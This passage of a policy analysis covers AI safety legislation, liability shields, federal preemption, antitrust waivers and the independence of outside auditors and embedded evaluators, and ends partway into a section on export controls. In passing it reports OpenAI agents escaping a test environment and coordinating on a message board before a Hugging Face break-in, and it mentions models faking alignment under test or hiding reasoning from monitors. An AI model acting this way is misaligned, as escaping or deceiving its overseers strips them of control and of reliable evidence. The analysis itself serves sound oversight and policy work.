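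The duty in the last row of the table, to be able to shut down every copy of a model, would rule out open release, and closed-model companies would profit. It might still be justified for a model that could guide a novice through making a pandemic virus, since nobody could undo the release. Maine could treat baitfish differently from salmon because it had no way to inspect baitfish, and a government could make a similar argument about weights it cannot recall. The government would have to show that the model has this ability and that no comparable model is already available to download. It should also lift the ban if developers learn to build safeguards that users cannot remove.

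## Which existing checks does the policy take away?

A safety bill can remove protections as well as add them. In February 2026 an Illinois state senator introduced SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*. The bill described safety documents that AI developers could choose to publish. A developer that published them would no longer have had to compensate the victims of a disaster it caused through carelessness. Someone who read only the title and the list of documents would have missed this exemption, which was the bill's main effect.

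AI companies already face state laws, lawsuits from people they harm, and competition law, which bars rivals from making deals at the public's expense. An observer should therefore read what a bill repeals, blocks or excuses as closely as what it requires.

### How a liability shield changes incentives

Lawsuits compensate injured people, and the prospect of paying gives companies a reason to be careful. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) warns that immunity takes away both benefits.

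Suppose, with invented figures, that a safeguard costs a developer $20 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of a $1 billion accident from 5 per cent to 1 per cent. Expected damage falls from $50 million to $10 million a year. Suppose also that the developer pays for all damage unless a liability shield protects it, and that a safety certificate costs $5 million.

| Rule | Developer's expected cost without the safeguard | With the safeguard | Cheaper choice |
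|---|---|---|---|
| Full liability | $50 million | $30 million | Buy it |
| Shield with no conditions | Nothing | $20 million | Skip it |
| Shield for certified developers, and the certificate requires the safeguard | $50 million | $25 million | Buy it |
| Shield for certified developers, but the certificate does not require the safeguard | $5 million | $25 million | Skip it |

A demanding certificate keeps the public as safe as full liability does, although the victims of any remaining accidents receive no compensation. With a weak certificate, expected damage is five times as high, and the developer pays for none of it.

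Real lawsuits are less predictable. Victims usually have to prove that the developer failed to take reasonable care. Liability also works badly for the largest disasters, because a company cannot pay more than it has. If a developer worth $50 billion causes $1 trillion in damage, victims can recover at most a twentieth of their losses. A 0.1 per cent chance of that disaster means an expected loss of $1 billion for the public but only $50 million for the company.

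This is a reason to have regulation as well as liability. Amodei wants both, as thezvi notes, while Sacks would rely mainly on product liability. A liability shield would therefore undermine both plans.

### The Illinois shield

SB 3444 covered "critical harms", meaning death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage. An advanced model had to cause or materially enable the harm, either through a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon or by acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it. A developer would not have been liable if it had published a safety protocol and a report on the model, and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. Recklessness roughly means knowingly taking a serious and unjustified risk, so a developer that published both documents but forgot an obvious test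 would not have been liable.

The conditions asked for little:

- The protocol had to summarise the developer's tests and safeguards, but they did not have to meet any minimum standard.
- The developer had to follow its protocol before releasing the model. The condition did not mention following it afterwards.
- The developer could redact proprietary information, and no official had the job of checking the redactions.
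- The developer needed no new documents if it foresaw no material difference in capabilities or risks from a model it had already evaluated in a similar way.

A developer with a similar protocol could also qualify by accepting European safety requirements or by letting a federal agency evaluate its models. The federal evaluation would bring in an outsider, but the developer would keep its shield even if the results were bad.

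The liability shield also applied only to the largest harms. If a careless developer's model helped someone injure 99 people with a chemical weapon, the victims could sue the developer, but if 100 were injured, none of them could. Companies understandably want protection from claims that could bankrupt them, but a bill that grants it needs another way to keep them careful, and SB 3444 mainly required paperwork.

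Tolomia's *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits* (2026) cites Wired's report that OpenAI backed the bill. PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability* (2026) calls this a notable shift for a company that had mostly defended itself against restrictive bills. The bill stalled. The Illinois General Assembly's official record, *SB3444* (2026), shows that the Senate extended the bill's deadline three times and returned it to the Assignments committee on 22 May, and it lists no committee vote.

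The same legislature passed SB 315, the Illinois law that requires yearly audits, with support from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026). So OpenAI backed both a bill that would have excused it from lawsuits and one that subjects it to audits.

SB 315 contains no private right of action, as McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* notes. Individuals therefore cannot sue a developer under the act for breaking it. This does not cancel any rights to sue that people already have, though it is easy to mistake for protection from lawsuits.

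### Certification in exchange for protection

Dean Ball, who also argued for regulating large developers rather than particular models, proposed a more demanding bargain. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, describes it in these steps:

1. A government commission licenses private organisations to set safety standards for AI developers.
2. A developer may join one of these organisations, which audits it every year and certifies it if it meets the standards.
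3. Certification protects the developer from tort claims, which are civil claims for injury or damage, when other people misuse its models.
4. The developer loses this protection if it is reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, or if the organisation withdraws its certificate.
5. The commission can revoke the licence of a negligent organisation. Every developer that the organisation certified then loses its protection.

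Ball included the final step to stop developers from choosing the most lenient certifier, since one client's disaster could end the protection of all the certifier's other clients. He calls it a blunt instrument and wants the commission to use it only for serious misconduct. Officials may also be slow to use it, because they would be punishing several companies for one company's failure.

His shield is narrower than the one in Illinois. It would not cover a model that escaped from its developer's own test environment, as OpenAI's agents did more than a year after he wrote. He also suggests that protection could weaken or end above a limit such as $500 million in damage, whereas SB 3444 protected developers only from the largest claims.

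Ball defends the bargain by comparing AI to electricity and the telephone network. Victims of telephone fraud cannot sue the telephone company, and he thinks AI developers need similar protection because people can use intelligence for almost anything. Without a shield, he argues, judges and juries without special expertise would write the first safety standards, one peculiar case at a time. Plaintiffs also tend to sue whoever has the most money. He cites estimates that victims receive about half of the money courts award, compared with 85 per cent under the federal vaccine-injury programme. Developers would know in advance what certification required, and the shield would give them a reason to volunteer for it.

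The comparison with electricity is weak for biological and cyber attacks. A power company cannot tell which customers are planning a crime, but an AI developer can train a model to refuse dangerous requests and can watch for people who make them. Ball himself lists this monitoring among the tasks for which only the developer could take primary responsibility. His shield would therefore reduce the legal pressure on developers at a point where their safeguards could stop an attack. The vaccine programme also compensates the people it prevents from suing, while Ball's outline includes no compensation fund.

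### What survived of California's SB 813

California considered a similar bargain in SB 813. Fathom, an organisation that hoped to become one of the certifiers, sponsored the bill. Ball was a fellow at Fathom, though he wrote that his views were his own.

| Version of SB 813 | Legal protection from certification or an audit |
|---|---|
| March 2025 | A complete defence to claims for injury or property damage, except for intentional misconduct |
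| May 2025 | A presumption that the developer took reasonable care, which evidence could overcome |
| January 2026 | None among the listed provisions |
| Signed in September 2026 | A court may consider the audit, but it does not decide the case |

The Judiciary Committee objected that under the March version, a company could buy certified software for self-driving cars, notice serious faults, use it anyway and kill a pedestrian, and the family could sue neither the company nor the developer. The committee also feared that companies would avoid looking for dangers, because knowing about them might make a later accident look intentional. It feared, too, that certifiers would lower their standards to compete for clients.

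Consumer lawyers opposed the bill, but so did two business groups, the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet. The business groups complained that the certifiers would exclude industry. They apparently did not think immunity made up for being unable to help write the standards.

Senator Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, agreed to replace the immunity with a presumption, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). Plural Policy (2025) reports that the bill stalled in that committee on 23 May 2025. By January 2026, the presumption was no longer among the provisions listed in the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026), and TechNet was complaining that the framework "lacks clear incentives".

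GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the final text, which Governor Newsom signed on 9 September 2026. The law does not require any developer to hire a verifier. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit under the law's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. A good audit might still sway a jury. But the Consumer Attorneys of California pointed out in 2025 that courts could already consider whether a company had followed reasonable safety practices, so the final law kept hardly any special protection for developers.

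California's new law will test whether developers volunteer for audits without being offered immunity. It takes effect on 1 January, according to Senator McNerney's office, and the state has until the start of 2028 to set criteria for the verifiers. If leading developers seek audits, the case for offering immunity will weaken. But the evidence may be hard to interpret, because Illinois will require audits from 2028 and a company might use the same audit in both states.

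### Federal floors and ceilings

A federal law can set a minimum standard that states may exceed (a floor) or prevent states from requiring more (a ceiling). If Congress blocks state rules without writing its own, nothing replaces the rules it blocked.

The moratorium that Congress considered in 2025 would have barred state AI laws for ten years. Amodei opposed it partly because it came with no federal safety law. The Senate removed it from a budget bill by 99 votes to 1, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

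President Trump then tried to act without Congress. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), his executive order of December 2025 created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also denied some federal broadband money to states whose AI laws were "onerous". In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a statement that federal rules override some state AI laws. Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center, argues that neither the president nor the commission can override state law.

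States can weaken or abandon AI safety requirements before a court rules on them. In May 2026 Colorado replaced an AI law that the Justice Department and xAI had challenged, and Butler's group said the replacement dropped important safety and testing requirements. In Utah, a bill requiring safety plans and incident reports died after the White House called it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Neither case proves that federal pressure changed the result, but anyone who looked only for federal statutes would miss both.

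In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft that would override state AI laws for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). Unlike the moratorium, the draft would require something in return: large developers would undergo audits twice a year, more often than Illinois requires. A safety group still thought the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

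The same two members introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. Section 9(b) would have stopped states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. It would have preserved laws that apply to everyone, as well as state rules on protecting minors, states' own purchases, and the people and companies that use AI. On 19 November Trahan released an outline that would change this clause to set a minimum standard that states could exceed, but the full text was still not public at the end of the month.

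Suppose a federal law required companies to report incidents within 15 days and did not require audits. Illinois would keep its 72-hour deadline and yearly audits if the law let states set stricter rules (a floor), but would lose both if it didn't (a ceiling). A ceiling could also reduce protection for people in states with no AI law, because the leading developers all operate in Illinois and its audits already cover the models those people use.

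A ceiling can also stop states from correcting mistakes. California's incident-reporting rule did not cover the Hugging Face break-in, and the July version of section 9(b) might have prevented the state from widening the rule. Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote the Utah bill, objected, "Three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

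A policy can also leave a gap if it overrides state rules for developers that its own rules don't cover. The FRONTIER Act applies only to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, but section 9(b) refers to AI developers in general. If courts applied that clause to smaller developers, neither federal nor state safety rules would cover a model such as DeepSeek's R1, which needed far less computing power.

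### Conflicting state rules

Companies have a fair complaint about having to obey many different state laws. The Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA) counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025. Its head, Matt Schruers, points to states that require websites to verify users' ages but restrict the personal information needed to do so, a conflict that a company can't resolve by following the stricter rule. He also warns that small businesses bear the heaviest costs and that some services may leave states whose laws are difficult to follow. CCIA also estimates that federal preemption would save the US government about $600 billion by 2035, but this is less persuasive because it depends on the association's own assumptions about how much faster companies would adopt AI.

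The state laws on catastrophic risk conflict much less. A company that reports an incident within 72 hours has also met California's 15-day deadline, and the most expensive duties apply only to companies with revenue above $500 million. The complaint would be stronger if many more states wrote their own definitions and audit rules. That may happen soon. Democrats won full control of six more states in November, and Lau, Frame and colleagues think states may move faster than Congress (*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

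A federal floor would not remove these differences. Courts would also have to decide which state laws were more protective, and companies would have reason to contest those decisions. Congress could reduce the burden by setting common definitions and a single reporting form while letting states require more. Butler wants the floor to match the strongest state protections and wants courts to resolve direct contradictions between federal and state law.

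Opponents of broad preemption also disagree about which issues need uniform national rules. Fiefia would have the federal government handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines and leave deepfakes and children's safety to the states. Thezvi is open to federal preemption on deepfakes and children's safety but not on the most advanced models. The risk of a catastrophe that crosses state lines is a good reason to set a national minimum, but not a reason to stop states from exceeding it.

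### When rivals agree to slow down

American antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to limit what they make or sell. An AI company can delay a model on its own, but two companies that agree to delay theirs may break the law, even if they do it for safety. In September, Amodei asked for a "narrow waiver" covering "certain kinds of safety conversations", according to The American Conservative. Ball warns that companies sharing safety research could face antitrust problems, and suggests that a government or private body act as an intermediary.

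Townhall quotes Sacks as replying, "Stop pretending antitrust law has to be suspended so you can form a cartel". A cartel is a group of companies that agree not to compete. Suppose two companies each spend $10 billion a year on training models, mostly to keep up with each other. If both cut this to $6 billion, neither falls behind and each saves $4 billion a year, but their customers wait longer for better products. The slower pace might also prevent a disaster. The companies would save the same amount whether they agreed for safety or for profit.

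Sincere safety agreements and cartels both need a way to catch cheats, so inspections alone don't show which one a policy creates. The American Conservative compares Amodei's plan with the old railway cartels, which wanted published rates so that members could catch anyone offering secret discounts. The difference depends on whether the inspectors check safeguards or help companies monitor one another's prices and products.

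A waiver could include limits that would make it less useful to a cartel:

| Limit | How it would help | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow scope | Companies may discuss security flaws, incidents and test results, but not prices, customers or wages. | A shared delay reduces competition even if nobody mentions prices. |
| Government supervision | An official attends the meetings, approves each agreement and can end it. | The official may depend on the companies for information. |
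| Publication | Outsiders can read each agreement and the reasons for it. | Publishing product plans would help the companies coordinate, so those should stay private. |
| Expiry | A delay ends unless officials find that the danger remains. | Officials may renew it out of habit. |

The scope of an antitrust waiver matters most. Companies that warn one another about a security flaw still compete almost as much as before, but agreeing on release dates removes a great deal of competition. A waiver for "safety conversations" should specify whether it covers agreements about dates. If it does, each delay should depend on a specific danger and end when the companies have dealt with it.

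The government could also require companies to slow down. They would then not need an agreement with their rivals, so they would not need a waiver. Amodei calls regulation of all the leading American developers the most effective method. Passing a law takes time, which is a good argument for a waiver lasting a few months but not for one lasting years.

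## Who verifies compliance, and can the verifier say no?

A duty to test models, or an agreement to slow down, protects people only if someone notices when a company breaks it. Most proposals for AI law therefore provide for an outside auditor, evaluator or verifier, whom supporters usually call independent. An observer can examine four things about any such arrangement:

- who chooses the verifier and who pays
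- what the verifier may see
- whether the verifier may publish its findings
- what happens to a company that fails

A bad answer to one of these four questions can outweigh good answers to the other three. For example, an auditor who has full access but may not publish the findings protects the public only if the auditor reports to an official who can act on them. The best evidence on how audits are affected by who chooses and pays the auditor comes from factories in India.

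### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, ordered plants likely to pollute heavily to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor. As formal safeguards, the state pollution board recertified audit teams every two years and could decertify those that cheated, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, cost roughly 40,000. At that price, some auditors were probably not taking all the readings they reported.

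Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tried out a different system together with the pollution board. From 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, they picked about half at random for a package of four changes:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
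2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
3. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Under the old system, 29 per cent of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of these false readings were just below the limit, where they were less likely to attract attention than a suspiciously low one. The new system cut false reports by 23 percentage points, or 80 per cent.

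About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that the plants' average emissions had fallen by 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely readings usually vary). The dirtiest plants accounted for most of the fall. The board kept its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, so those plants risked the most if auditors reported honestly.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and Duflo and colleagues found that these firms reported more truthfully when the plant had neither chosen nor paid them. The difference therefore came from the arrangement, not from the kind of firm that took part. For someone judging an AI auditor, the contract may be more informative than the auditor's reputation.

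The trial could not show which of the four changes mattered most, because the treated plants received all four together. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes support one another. If nobody repeated the readings, a plant could bribe an auditor it had not chosen, and if plants could choose their auditors, one known for leniency would still attract customers.

### How much carries over to AI

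Duflo and colleagues warned that their results on pollution auditing might not apply to other industries. One important difference with AI auditing is that two technicians who sample the same chimney should get similar numbers, while no comparable standard exists for judging whether a model could help someone build a weapon. Two honest evaluators may therefore disagree, so a gap between their findings does not show that either is cheating.

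The model may also behave differently when it is being tested. Anthropic wants its evaluators to be able to recognise when a model is only pretending to be aligned, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). A factory can run its filters only on the day the auditor comes, but an unannounced visit can catch it. Surprising a model is harder if it can tell a test from ordinary use.

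Repeat checks should work better when they examine a company's conduct. A second evaluator could find out whether a developer ran the tests it described, whether its logs are complete, and how quickly its staff answered alerts.

Random checks also deter less when there are few audits. If each report has a one-in-five chance of being rechecked, an auditor who fakes ten has an 89 per cent chance of having at least one rechecked (1 − 0.8¹⁰). For an evaluator who writes only three reports a year and fakes them all, the chance is 49 per cent. An AI regulator would therefore have to recheck a larger share of reports, perhaps all of them.

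Random assignment also needs a pool of auditors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms working in the trial's first year, but few organisations can assess the most capable AI models. Paying auditors from a central fund would transfer to AI most easily, because it works the same way whatever the auditor is measuring.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting embedded evaluators and said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Within days, OpenAI agreed that assessors should have "editorial independence".

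The companies were less generous in the negotiations that followed. As late as 5 October, both wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two unnamed people quoted in *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report published by The Indian Express. The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. One proposal was for employees to watch the evaluators at work, and another would have stopped an evaluator embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. The second restriction might prevent leaks, but it would also shrink the already small pool of evaluators and make each one more dependent on a single company.

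Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and that its past evaluators had controlled their own methods and conclusions. OpenAI said it redacted confidential information but did not seek approval rights over the full text of reports.

On 15 October Anthropic announced its terms, which CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes as three tiers.

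| Tier | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest, including the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio | Narrow investigations | Anthropic must approve |
| Middle | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can require redactions |
| Highest, so far only METR | Similar to an employee's | Similar to the middle tier |

Six METR staff now have Anthropic computers, office space and roughly the same internal tools as the company's own risk assessors. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the models' architecture. However, Anthropic generally tries to share architectural details when the stakes justify it, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*.

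Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions in narrow categories defined in advance, but METR may say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified, as long as it does not reveal the redacted content. This right is valuable because readers who cannot see the redacted text can still learn that METR, which has seen it, objects to the redaction.

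SecureBio has much weaker rights. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic must approve everything in SecureBio's own report. Some of what SecureBio learns could help an attacker, which is a good reason for redactions but does not explain why Anthropic needs to approve the rest. Anthropic says that new evaluators are still learning how its models work, and that it will consider giving SecureBio more freedom after the review.

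Thezvi thinks the companies have fallen short of their promise of employee-like access because they have intellectual property to hide. The restrictions on METR support his view, but how much they matter depends on what the evaluator is trying to find out. An evaluator can learn whether staff ignored an alarm without knowing a model's architecture, but might need to know the architecture to judge whether the model could hide its reasoning from the monitors.

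Anthropic compares the arrangement to banking, where regulators station examiners inside the largest banks, but concedes that the parallel is imperfect. The most important difference is that regulators choose the bank examiners, whereas Anthropic chose METR itself and no law requires it to keep METR.

The investigation of the Hugging Face break-in shows why that matters. METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI, though they had planned only two. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last of their three visits, after pointing out gaps. They edited the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments, and OpenAI redacted non-public information.

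The investigators stood by their findings and praised the access they eventually received. Apart from the redactions and those edits, they said, the report had lost nothing important to its conclusions. But they also said that some of their drafting and redaction decisions were influenced by worry about deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents. An evaluator that takes no money from a company may still depend on the company to invite it back.

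A legal right of entry would remove that worry. CNA reports that METR has proposed steps that don't require a law. Developers would allow private interviews with staff, publish assessments promptly, and be open about redactions and limits on access. Private interviews would help most with failures like OpenAI's in the summer, when some staff knew about the agents' message board weeks before the attack.

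### The Accenture contract

In September, Anthropic chose Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. Faculty is to test Anthropic's models and their safeguards. The American Conservative reported that Anthropic was paying Accenture $1 billion over five years, but Anthropic wrote in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that the two companies "each expect to invest at least $1 billion" over that period in building capacity for such work. Accenture therefore plans to spend its own money too, and Anthropic's investment is not necessarily a fee to Accenture.

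Still, the critics have a point about payment. Anthropic chose Accenture and funds its work directly, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. Gujarat's plants also chose and paid their auditors before the reform. Anthropic apparently sees the problem too, since it says the money should come from pooled or government sources in the long term. The partnership is not exclusive, so Anthropic can bring in other evaluators, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation*.

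In December 2025, Accenture and Anthropic also announced a joint business group to help clients adopt Claude, with training for about 30,000 Accenture staff, according to Anthropic (2025). Accenture therefore makes money from the product that Faculty is supposed to examine, and a frightening report could put off Accenture's customers.

On the day Anthropic announced the evaluation contract, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter on evaluator independence. They wrote that evaluators should not belong to AI companies, have "other significant commercial business" with them, or accept payment that depends on the findings. Accenture would struggle to meet the condition on other business. Accenture also fits poorly with the criteria Anthropic published in October, which include financial independence from the company under evaluation.

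None of this shows that Faculty will be lenient with Anthropic. Accenture is large enough to survive losing one client, and its reputation would suffer if a model it had passed caused a disaster. But many of Gujarat's auditors misreported even though they also risked their reputations and their licences.

### Is METR too close to Anthropic?

METR says it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives, which avoids the most obvious conflict of interest. Anthropic said in September that METR would use its own funds for any embedded work. Critics including David Sacks still question METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

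The American Conservative makes the charge in more detail. It reports that METR gets part of its funding from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, now works at Anthropic. He is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, who is Dario Amodei's sister.

Karnofsky's job and marriage personally link Anthropic to Open Philanthropy, which reportedly funded METR. These links don't break METR's stated rule, which covers companies and executives but not a foundation whose co-founder went to work for one of those companies. The article does not give the amount or dates of Open Philanthropy's funding. METR could clear this up by publishing a dated list of its donors.

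The claim that these links bias METR's work is an inference. It is true only if the money matters to METR, someone with a stake in Anthropic influences that money or METR believes so, and METR changes its findings as a result. The American Conservative offers no evidence of such a change.

In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little catastrophic risk from its models automating research and development. METR examined the argument with the help of non-public material and published its conclusion in *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*: "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." An evaluator that wanted to protect Anthropic's sales would have been less likely to publish this criticism.

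But the review is weaker evidence against another suspicion, that METR exaggerates AI's dangers and so helps Anthropic win the regulation it wants, because an evaluator with that bias might well publish a critical review. Critics who allege bias should therefore specify its direction.

Repeat checks like Gujarat's could test both versions. An evaluator with different funders and different views about AI risk could redo a random sample of METR's work. If METR consistently found more or less danger than the second evaluator, the critics would have stronger evidence than METR's connections. Having several evaluators would also address a concern of Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, who welcomed embedded evaluators but did not want a handful of organisations to control oversight.

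METR guards against leaks and informal influence by restricting access to the embedded team's work. According to Clubic, even METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects cannot see it.

### What happens after a bad report

METR can say publicly that Anthropic is wrong, but it cannot fine the company or delay a model. Publicity may be enough to influence a company that markets itself as safe, but it will have less effect on one whose customers and investors do not care about safety.

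The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page agreement of 29 September 2026, has the same limitation. President Trump signed it with executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. According to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, the accord has four layers: internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives the reports and oversees the company's response.

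Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is not legally enforceable. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that it does not appoint a common auditor or specify a testing method. Each company can therefore choose its own auditor, and the companies are to meet regularly to develop the testing standards themselves.

The board committee is the most promising of the four layers because it lets an auditor report to someone other than the managers whose work it criticises. A future law could make the commitments compulsory. Until then, a company that ignores its auditor is only breaking a promise, although a court might one day treat that as evidence of negligence.

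California's AB 1405, a bill introduced in 2025, would regulate the auditors themselves. As proposed, it would require AI auditors to enrol with the state before auditing under state law, and the state would publish information about them and let people report misconduct. This would help outsiders find out who is auditing whom. But Gujarat also had certified auditors, and the threat of losing certification did not keep them honest while the plants they audited chose and paid them. A register of auditors is also of limited use if developers don't have to be audited, and neither SB 53 nor SB 813 requires it. Illinois will require yearly audits from 2028, backed by modest fines.

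The European Union's AI Act gives officials much more power. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents from a developer and require access to a model for evaluation, either by the Commission or by independent experts it appoints. It can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and it can restrict a model or order its withdrawal. For a company with revenue of $50 billion, the maximum fine would be $1.5 billion, compared with California's maximum of $1 million for a single violation.

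Under the European system, the developer cannot choose the verifier or ignore a bad result. The system's weak point is publication, because the act requires officials and their experts to protect trade secrets. The public may therefore learn less from a European investigation than from a METR report. The powers were only four months old in December 2026, too new to judge how firmly the Commission will use them against the largest American companies.

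### One framework for the law, another for the company

Even a powerful verifier may check a document the company wrote for the law instead of the one it follows. Thezvi points out that Anthropic wrote a Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy SB 53 while keeping its existing voluntary safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy. He takes this as proof that the company will write one submission for the law and a different one "for real" if it has to. He also doubts that a law could make required risk reports hard for xAI or Meta to game, or for Anthropic, OpenAI or Google if they decided to try.

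A company may have honest reasons for keeping two documents. If it can be fined for breaking its published framework, it has reason to promise only what it is certain to deliver there, and to put its more ambitious aims in a document that carries less risk. But an auditor who checks only the published framework may certify perfect compliance with a cautious minimum without learning how the company decides whether to release a model.

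The danger is greater if the internal policy is laxer than the legal framework. Staff might follow the internal policy and produce the paperwork for the legal framework afterwards, much as some of Gujarat's auditors seem to have written down readings that nobody took. An embedded evaluator could detect this by picking a few important decisions, such as a release or a restarted test, and checking which document the staff used at the time.

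A law could give auditors the right to see both documents and require them to report any important differences. It should probably not fine companies for missing the targets in a stricter voluntary policy, because they could avoid those fines by weakening the policy.

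## When does a safety measure mainly enlarge the power of the state?

An auditor's findings carry more weight when officials can act on them, as the European Commission now can by fining a developer or withdrawing its model. But officials with such powers could also censor opponents, reward friendly companies or raise money. Six features of a measure show how easily they could do so:

1. Discretion: does the law say when officials should act, or may they act whenever they see fit?
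2. Reach: does the power stop at the hazard, or does it cover things that have nothing to do with it?
3. Secrecy: can the public learn when officials used the power, against whom and why?
4. Appeal: can an independent court examine the facts and cancel the decision in time to matter?
5. Expiry: does the power end on a fixed date unless the legislature renews it?
6. Other uses: can officials use the data or money they collect for something else?

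Officials need some discretion because no legislature can foresee every danger, and they sometimes need secrecy. One bad answer therefore proves little, but several suggest that the state is gaining power it doesn't need to address the hazard. Even then, the measure might still reduce catastrophic risk.

### China's registration rules

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) cover chatbots and similar services offered to the public in mainland China. If a service has "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization", its provider must carry out a security assessment and register its algorithms. Providers must also uphold the "Core Socialist Values" and keep out content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system or harms the nation's image.

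National Technical Committee 260, a Chinese standards body, explained how to do the assessment in *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), which lists 31 risks.

| Group | Risks listed | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Violations of socialist values | 8 | Subverting state power, separatism, promoting terrorism |
| Discrimination | 9 | Bias by ethnicity, gender or age |
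| Commercial violations | 5 | Infringing copyright, revealing trade secrets |
| Violations of people's rights | 7 | Defamation, breaches of privacy |
| Failures in sensitive services | 2 | Inaccurate or unreliable medical information |

The rules on political content required providers to have a list of banned keywords and recommended at least 200 for each of the eight risks in the first group. A model had to refuse at least 95 per cent of a sample of forbidden questions and no more than 5 per cent of a sample of permitted ones. The permitted sample included questions about China's political system, so a chatbot could not pass by avoiding politics altogether.

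The document dealt with catastrophe in one general sentence. Providers were to pay attention to the risk that AI might deceive people, copy or modify itself, write malware, or help create biological or chemical weapons. None of these dangers appeared by name among the 31 risks. The ban on content that endangers national security might cover instructions for a weapon, but a provider could apparently have met every numerical target without asking its model any questions about pathogens.

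The rules are also poorly suited to preventing a catastrophe because they depend on whether a model is offered to the public, not on how capable it is. A weak chatbot with a large audience must be registered, while a laboratory can develop a far more capable model without registering it if the model is not offered to the public. The rules would not cover an accident like OpenAI's in July 2026, which involved an unreleased model.

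Under the measures, inspectors can require a provider to explain its training data and algorithms, but they must keep trade secrets and personal information confidential. Officials can order a provider to suspend its service. The measures give users a right to complain but don't describe an appeal for providers, though other Chinese laws may allow one. The measures are called "interim" but have no end date.

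Mimi Zou, a legal scholar, concludes in *Navigating China's Regulatory Approach to Generative Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models* that China's rules particularly target the safety of information content. The provisions on political speech fit the definition of a pretextual measure because the government presents them as safety requirements, but they do not reduce catastrophic risk and they help the state control what people read, an aim the government did not hide. The same registration system could also reduce catastrophic risk if officials added serious tests for weapons and loss of control. Outsiders could check a revised list to see whether officials had done so.

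### Can a payment make a chip safer?

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips since 2022 to limit China's ability to develop advanced AI and military systems, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). The restrictions could reduce catastrophic risk if they kept computing power from a developer or an army that would use it recklessly. They would achieve less if China made enough good chips of its own. American AI companies also gain when Chinese rivals have fewer chips, and that commercial interest is relevant to Amodei's call for "holding the line on export controls".

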